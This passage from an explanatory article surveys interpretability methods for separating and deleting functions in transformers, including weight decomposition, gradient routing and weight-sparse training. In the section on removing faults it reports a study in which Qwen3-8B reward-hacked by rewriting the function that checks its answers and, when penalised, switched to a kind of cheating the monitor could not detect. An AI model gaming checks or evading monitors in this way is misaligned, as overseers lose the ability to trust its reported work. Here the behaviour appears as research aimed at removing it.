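Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter at each token. Training then removes the other pieces in random and deliberately harmful combinations, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. This left about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 matter at each token.

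This also splits a head's attention. Before the softmax, the score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, so one can delete a single reason for attending and keep the others. (A pair usually acts in several heads at once, however.)

The decomposition loses little when all the pieces are present, but much more when only the necessary ones remain. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had the same loss.

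| Pieces in place | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces, others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

A long enough search could still find a combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal wrecked the model's predictions, so a set of pieces labeled "unnecessary" is not always safe to delete. Some pieces also seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when their input was positive and the other when it was negative, so splitting a head does not guarantee single-purpose parts.

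Bushnaq and colleagues tried one edit, changing the output of a piece in an MLP layer so that the model would finish every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit worked, but a small adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the same goal with fewer side effects. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour handled by a few pieces that do little else.

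Weight decomposition has advanced quickly. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) demonstrated an earlier version of the technique on toy models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies a related method to the attention and MLP matrices of models as large as Qwen3-8B. But nobody appears to have used a decomposition of either outputs or weights to correct an attention head's errors and then counted how many correct answers became wrong.

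### Reserving a head during training

Ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to separate helpful and harmful functions. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model with two conflicting tasks, training gathers the conflicting features in particular heads. Removing those heads improves one task and harms the other, even though training had found the best possible solution for the two tasks combined.

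In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a technique for controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. The model processes every example normally, but during the update a mask blocks learning in all but the chosen parts. Related material often ends up in the same parts even when it isn't labelled. When the researchers routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

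Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 heads in each layer, plus 64 MLP units, for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parts so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model.

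After training, the researchers zeroed the reserved parts. The model lost much of its knowledge of biology, while its predictions on general topics were about as good as those of an ordinary model trained with 5% to 6% less compute. That is a small loss in general performance for deleting a head from every layer, and it suggests that deletion is much safer when training has prepared the model for it.

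Little of the reserved knowledge leaked into the rest of the model, even when labels were missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled total.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put several topics into separate MLP modules and left the attention heads shared. A small model trained this way on children's stories performed as well on the main topics as an ordinary model trained with 94% of the compute. The figure was 96% for a model trained without the unwanted stories, so most of the loss did not come from the modules. The method's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

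These experiments separate topics, and deleting a topic also removes correct answers about it. Separating a wrong dependency would be harder because there may be no examples that teach only that dependency. For example, "The guard slept" is a correct sentence, but training on it also reinforces linking the verb to the nearest noun. Routing such sentences to a reserved head would put useful knowledge of grammar there as well.

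### Deleting a fault and keeping the skill

Routing is more promising when some training examples clearly show the fault. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target and write out the function that checks its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the check.

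The researchers added two groups of neurons to every MLP layer. An automatic monitor flagged one of the three known ways to cheat and missed the others. Training on flagged solutions updated only the second group, while training on all other solutions updated both. They also trained the first group alone on programming problems that offered no way to cheat. After training, they deleted the second group.

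Before the deletion, the model used the flagged kind of cheating in up to 38% of its solutions. Afterwards, cheating of every kind was close to zero, and on a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before this training. The routing was essential to this result. When the researchers trained both groups on everything and then deleted the second, the model was similarly skilled but still cheated about 22% of the time. Penalising flagged solutions was no better, because the model switched to a kind of cheating the monitor could not detect and used it about 26% of the time.

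This is the closest any of these studies comes to removing a fault while keeping the correct behaviour. The 16 points are a net gain, so the deletion could still have made some correct answers wrong. The method separates a fault while the model is learning it, so an engineer with a finished model would have to retrain it. The removable parts were MLP neurons, so the result does not show that attention heads would separate as cleanly.

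### Models with few connections

Weight-sparse training is meant to separate all of a transformer's functions at once, without labels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The parts needed for a simple task had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as in an ordinary model with the same loss. For example, to close a string with the right quotation mark, one head used a single channel to find the opening mark and another to carry its type.

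These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Their circuits also still share some parts, especially on harder tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, but that one weight can take part in many circuits.

Even a well-separated circuit can produce both right and wrong answers. One of Gao and colleagues' models predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. A head measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets.

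Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (all numbers here are invented). After ten tokens, a simple list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list runs to 20 tokens, the average drops to 0.1 and the model closes only one bracket. If an earlier comment contains a stray bracket, a simple list can have two brackets in 12 tokens, which raises the average to 0.17 and makes the model close two brackets instead of one.

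Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The same average gives the right answer on short lists and the wrong one on long lists, so the head has no separate wrong signal to remove. Deleting the head would cause errors on short lists too. A repair would have to change the calculation, for instance by counting brackets instead of averaging them.
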